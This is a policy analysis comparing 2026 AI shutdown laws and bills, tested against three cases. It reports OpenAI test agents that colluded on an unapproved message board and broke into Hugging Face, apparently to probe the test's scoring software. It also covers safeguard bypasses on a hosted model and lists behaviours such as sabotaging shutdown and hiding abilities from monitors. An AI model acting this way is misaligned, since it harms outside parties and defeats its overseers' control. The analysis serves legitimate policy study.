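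This partial control fails against a small, competent group that needs only a few results. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on Firefox from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. At that price, an attacker needs neither a large cluster nor a public host. A takedown order might still keep the model from many less determined attackers for a week or two, which would help if Mozilla could get its fixes to users in that time.

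## Which targets do the laws and bills of 2026 name, and what falls outside them?

In June 2026 the US government restricted Fable 5 under export rules because it had no law for shutting down a dangerous AI model. The European Union had such a law, which became enforceable in August. Members of Congress, California's governor and Anthropic have since proposed other such laws, but none had taken effect by the start of December.

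### Where each text stands

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. Under Article 93, the European Commission can request that a model's provider meet its legal duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission normally gives the provider at least ten working days to comment before making a request, but it can act sooner in urgent cases.

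In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is still a bill. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors may have to reintroduce it. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* lists two rivals: the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, and a Senate draft from John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

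Anthropic wrote its own draft, the AEGIS Act, and showed it privately to lawmakers. Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE AI Act. Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

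California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November. It recommends giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom wanted the legislature to act within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, 2026). Legislators return on 7 December, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

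Ballot measure 25-0034, a separate California proposal, would create a state AI Safety Commission that could issue emergency orders. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) assessed it in January. The measure was not in force in November, when UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reported that the state had no power to shut down a model immediately.

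In 2024, the California Legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which would have required developers to be capable of a "full shutdown" before they began training a very large model. Newsom vetoed the bill, but he revived its "kill switch" idea in a September 2026 executive order, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

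| Text | Target | Addressee | Command | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | A general-purpose model on the EU market | The model's provider | Reduce the risk; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The EU market |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | An AI system that took over $100 million of computing power to develop | A company that runs the system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Stop inference, end access, suspend accounts or shut down; preserve the weights | The company's own service, with notice to its users |
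| AEGIS Act (Anthropic's draft) | The release or use of a leading model | The developer | Suspend the model, if a federal judge agrees | The developer's model; other federal agencies could not suspend it |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | A leading model that poses a serious and immediate danger | Leading AI companies | Stop the model | Nationwide, and states could set stricter rules |
| California report (recommendation) | A dangerous model, including its training; also the use of AI to design AI | The developer, working with its cloud companies | Shut down, by the least restrictive means; limit AI-designed AI | Companies under Californian law |
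| Ballot measure 25-0034 (not in force) | AI systems above a set level of capability | Large companies that do substantial AI research in California | Emergency orders; delay of new capabilities | Companies the commission registers |
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | A very large model, its training and its derivatives | The developer | Maintain the ability to shut all of them down | Only copies the developer controls |

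SB 1047 had the clearest target. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, the model itself and every derivative, as long as the developer controlled them. Derivatives included unmodified copies, fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. But the developer would have decided when to use its shutdown capability, and the state's Attorney General would have had to sue to enforce the law.

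### Reading the AI Kill Switch Act closely

The U.S. House of Representatives bill covers a company only if it runs a covered AI system or a product containing one, offers that technology to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar, and, counting its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. A cloud company that sells access to another company's model could therefore be covered in its own right, but a hospital that uses the model for its own patients' messages would not be.

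The words "such technology" leave unclear whether the revenue test applies to each model separately or to a company's AI business as a whole. The sponsors more likely meant the whole business. If the test applies to each model, a new model would fall outside the law during its most uncertain months. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and so earned nothing in 2025, which means no order could have covered it before January 2027, and then only if it had earned $500 million by the end of 2026. The Homeland Security Secretary could settle the question, because the bill requires the department to update its definitions of covered companies and technology every year.

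Models could also fall below the $100 million threshold as computing gets cheaper, because the bill measures the cost at the "prevailing market price". The earlier example of a leading training run, 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days, uses about 130 million chip-hours. It would exceed the threshold only while an H100 rents for more than about 77 cents an hour. SB 1047 avoided this problem by fixing the price at the start of training.

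An emergency order under the bill requires a "covered incident" that has already happened. There are four kinds:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
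- it escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

The bill lists four commands: stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It does not list halting a training run. The Secretary may order any action proportionate to the incident, which "may include" these four, so an official could argue that the Secretary can also halt training. A developer could reply that the bill requires companies to maintain only the ability to carry out the four listed commands. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not define "shut down." Under the bill as written, a company might close its service and preserve the weights as ordered, then go on training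 a copy of them.

A failure to obey might also go unpunished. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of finding it, the bill treats the violation as if it had not happened. A failure like that of OpenAI's automatic stop in September would probably bring no penalty, even if it delayed a government order. The exception is reasonable for paperwork but not for emergency shutdowns, which are of little use if they take a month to work.

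A company that defied an order could have to pay up to $20 million a day, though only after notice and a hearing. That would soon ruin a company earning $500 million a year, but one earning $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to disobey for some time. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene. The California ballot measure has heavier penalties, with fines of up to 20 per cent of a company's California revenue for some violations and prison terms of two to six years for certain deliberate ones.

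The bill has no clause on when an order ends. The California report recommends lifting a shutdown once the immediate danger has passed, followed by a state investigation of what went wrong.

### Testing the texts on three cases

The table shows how the laws and bills differ by applying each one to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, to a new hosted model whose safeguard has failed, and to a dangerous model that anyone can download.

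| Text | Agents attack an outside company during a test | Users get around a new hosted model's safeguard | A developer publishes dangerous weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Probably not; the power concerns models on the market | Yes, within the EU | Yes, but it cannot recover copies |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Doubtful, because of the testing exclusion | Probably not until serious harm has occurred | Probably not |
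| AEGIS Act | Only if a judge finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Only on the same condition | Before publication, if the developer is large enough |
| SAFE AI Act | Possibly; the final wording will decide | Yes, if the danger is serious and immediate | Before publication, perhaps; afterwards, doubtful |
| California report | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic and the developer does not act | Yes, on the same conditions | The developer's own service, but hardly other people's servers |
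| Ballot measure 25-0034 | Yes, if catastrophic harm is imminent | Yes, on the same condition; it might also delay the release | It might delay a Californian developer's release |
| SB 1047 | The developer would have needed a way to stop the agents | The developer would have needed a way to stop the model | Only copies the developer controls |

### Agents that attack during a test

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency reported that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. Representative Ted Lieu, the Kill Switch Act's main sponsor,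 wrote that the model went looking for the answer key (Lieu, 2026, *AI is already too powerful*), but METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring software worked.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. An official with every power in the table would not have known during the attack who should receive an order.

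Even after 20 July, the testing exclusion might have prevented an order under the Kill Switch Act. Anadolu concluded that the incident, which was the immediate reason for introducing the bill, would not necessarily have triggered it. The government could argue that the exclusion did not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" and OpenAI had plainly lost control of the environment. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still taking part in "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define.

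The exclusion protects laboratory tests for models that hide their abilities. Developers might look less hard for this behavior if every discovery could bring a shutdown order. But the bill could protect those tests and still cover an attack on outsiders by excluding only events that stay inside the test environment. Congress would have to make that change, because the Secretary's annual updates cannot alter the definition of a covered incident.

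One of the two models was also still in internal testing, so OpenAI had not offered it to anyone else. If the bill applies model by model, an order could have covered GPT-5.6 Sol but not the other, more advanced model.

The AEGIS draft lists a model evading its developer's controls as a reason to act. But the danger must be foreseeable and imminent, and must threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted that none of the incidents leading laboratories had disclosed caused harm on that scale. Commerce Department officials could argue that agents able to break into one platform might do much worse next time, but they would have to persuade a judge.

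Article 93 would have helped little, because taking a model off the market does not stop its developer from testing it. The AI Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

California's plan would cover a developer's internal work. According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the report behind the plan calls for companies to prepare containment procedures with their cloud providers, including ways to halt training and disable agents. Independent experts would regularly check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to other servers. The state would step in only if the danger was grave and the company could not or would not act.

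OpenAI moved to contain its agents once it identified them, so California would probably have had no reason to order a shutdown. The preparation could have mattered more than the order, because a working barrier between the 1,200 agents, or an alarm on the message board, might have stopped the attack before any official heard of it.

### A new model whose safeguard fails

Lieu uses the Fable 5 suspension to argue for his bill. He wrote that Washington had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument", with no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He is right that middle options were lacking, and his bill supplies several, but it probably would not have let the Secretary use any of them in June.

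A bypassed safeguard alone is not a covered incident. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something Anthropic wanted it to refuse, but the model had not sabotaged a shutdown or hidden anything, and nobody had died. An official might argue that the model had disobeyed its developer in a "high-stakes context", which the bill counts as a loss of control, but the exclusion would probably apply again because Amazon's work was a test. If a criminal had later used the same method to cause $100 million in damage, the Secretary could have issued an order, because Anthropic would not have intended the damage, but it would have come too late for the first victims.

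The bill does mention the risk of an incident that has not yet happened. When writing rules for companies, the Secretary must consider requiring them to have a range of measures they could use if there is "credible risk", such as slowing the service or disabling one ability. The simplest fix would be to allow emergency orders on the basis of credible risk as well.

Under the AEGIS draft, Commerce officials could not shut a model down themselves, even if they found an imminent danger (Business Today). They would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. In June, Anthropic could have shown that judge its tests in which weaker models found the same flaws, and the government might well have lost. CNA reports that the draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. The June letter came from Commerce itself, so lawyers would have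 to decide whether a new export licence requirement amounted to a suspension.

The California report suits this case better, at least if the danger was catastrophic. Under it, state officials could order an immediate halt, and the company could ask a court to lift it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the mildest measure that dealt with the threat. For Fable 5, that might have meant a stricter filter on hacking requests, or sending everyone to Opus 4.8, instead of a shutdown. According to CalMatters, the report would also let the state step in only when a company fails to act. That condition would have been in dispute in June, because the two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic had refused to act.

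The Commission could also have acted against a hosted model in Europe. Its power to "restrict" lets it ask for less than full withdrawal, and a provider can block European users without cutting off everyone else. This power is slower than the one Lutnick used, unless the Commission treats the matter as urgent.

The ballot measure might have worked before the release, because companies would have to notify the commission when they planned to expand an AI system's capabilities. The commission could then delay the expansion in limited circumstances. But in June the weakness was in the safeguards, and Amazon's researchers found it only after the release.

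### A dangerous model that anyone can download

An open-weight release would probably fall outside the Kill Switch Act. The bill covers companies that offer their technology through an API, a hosted service or a "similar mechanism", and it is not obvious that a download site counts as one. A developer that gives its weights away may also earn less from them than the bill's $500 million threshold. If the developer runs a large paid service, the Secretary could close that service, but other companies would keep running the same weights.

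The bill mentions open weights only indirectly. When the Secretary updates the definitions, one factor is how a system's weights "are made available". The resulting rule could cover open-weight developers or exempt them. Even if it covered them, the bill's commands would suit them badly, because a developer cannot stop inference on somebody else's computer. The bill also exempts a company that offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, and this exemption could cover a model published under a research licence.

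SB 1047 limited a shutdown to copies the developer controls. Without that limit, no developer could have published weights lawfully, because a developer can't promise to switch off other people's copies. According to Al Bayan, the California report says that models already on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

Article 93 applies more clearly, because a provider can put a model on the European market by offering it for download, but the meaning of a recall is unclear. Article 3 of the AI Act defines the recall of an AI *system* as a measure aimed at returning it to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use after deployers have received it. It defines withdrawal as a measure aimed at keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Article 93 applies both terms to models, but the Act does not define them for models.

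If the same definitions carry over, Mistral could obey a withdrawal by taking down its page on Hugging Face. For a recall, it could ask everyone to delete their copies. Since the definition depends on what a measure aims to achieve, an honest but unsuccessful appeal might be enough. The term "deployer" also excludes people who use AI for private, non-professional purposes, so a recall would not legally cover a hobbyist's copy.

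The AEGIS draft could work best before publication, because a judge could block a model's release. Anthropic's underlying framework applies only to big developers, according to Baker Botts. A company must train very large models and have either AI revenue above $500 million a year or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A smaller company could publish a dangerous model without being covered. The Californian ballot measure applies only to companies with substantial research in the state, so Moonshot could publish Kimi's weights from China without the commission having any say.

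### Would a kill switch work?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use the bill to solve cyber intrusions immediately. The July attack supports his view, since OpenAI took over a week to learn that its own agents were involved. But the bill would also require companies to maintain shutdown controls that work, which does not depend on officials acting quickly, and OpenAI's September failure is a good argument for that requirement.

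Thierer also fears "a false baseline of safety", in which companies do only what the law requires. That can happen with any minimum standard, and the objection would be stronger if the companies' voluntary controls had been working well in 2026. He draws a comparison with drones, where years of paperwork held back American companies while China's grew. That comparison concerns permission before use, but the Kill Switch Act requires no permission to release a model. His stronger point is that American law does not govern Chinese systems, as the open-weight case shows.

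His most serious worry is abuse, including the use of a kill switch against speech. In 2010 American politicians dropped a proposal for an emergency "internet kill switch" partly for that reason. The danger is real, since a federal judge found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would decide that an incident had occurred, issue the order, and then handle any request from the company to reconsider it. A court would review the order only afterwards.

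Lieu replies that the response would start with restrictions and reach a shutdown only as a last resort. He adds that society already builds emergency stops into factories, subways and power grids, and cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down. The poll measured support for a switch the company controls, which is less controversial than the government's power to order the company to use it.

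### Should a judge decide first?

Anthropic's draft goes much further than Lieu's in guarding against abuse, and critics think it goes too far. Commerce officials would have to make their case to a judge who owed no deference to them or to the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use (Hashim 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Hashim also quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic is more afraid of enforcement against itself than of the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

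An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as "sensible policies" and said it would let the government block or deter dangerous deployments (The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading laboratories had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Lieu's own examples give Anthropic some support. He compared his bill to the Consumer Product Safety Commission pulling hazardous toys from the market, but that commission has to persuade a judge when a product is an imminent hazard. The judge can grant temporary relief before deciding the case, and AEGIS would be much easier to defend if it had the same provision and a balanced list of harms to weigh. Under the California report's approach, an order would take effect at once, and the developer would have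 to seek an injunction. That sequence is clearly better when an agent is already attacking other computers. For a disputed jailbreak, a day in front of a judge might have spared millions of people an unnecessary shutdown.

*California SB 53* (2025), a law on the safety of leading models, defines catastrophic risk by the same figures as the high threshold in AEGIS, 50 people and $1 billion. Under SB 53, these figures determine which risks companies must report and plan for, whereas under AEGIS they would determine when a judge may stop a model, and an official would often have to prove the scale of a disaster that had not happened. The AEGIS list of causes, as Politico reported it, is also narrower than SB 53's, since it covers biological weapons but not chemical ones.

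Evidence for such a case would often come from the evaluators, who would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits, because AEGIS would let them certify themselves. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The California report recommends licensing auditors and suggests the state might assign them to companies.

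### Federal or state orders

AEGIS would override state laws on public risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim reports that its wording would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. If Congress passed the bill in that form, California could not carry out its plan for emergency shutdowns. Calvin thought AEGIS would probably make a court order against a leading model harder to get. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

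The SAFE AI Act's sponsors, by contrast, would let states adopt stronger protections. That would leave room for California's powers, but a company could then face two emergency orders at once. For example, a federal official might want a model kept running for hospitals while a state official wanted it shut off. The sponsors could avoid some of these conflicts by having officials consult one another before acting, as the Kill Switch Act already requires of federal departments.

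In the same week as Newsom's report, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks its agents had carried out. A successful suit could make developers more careful, but it would not stop an attack in progress.
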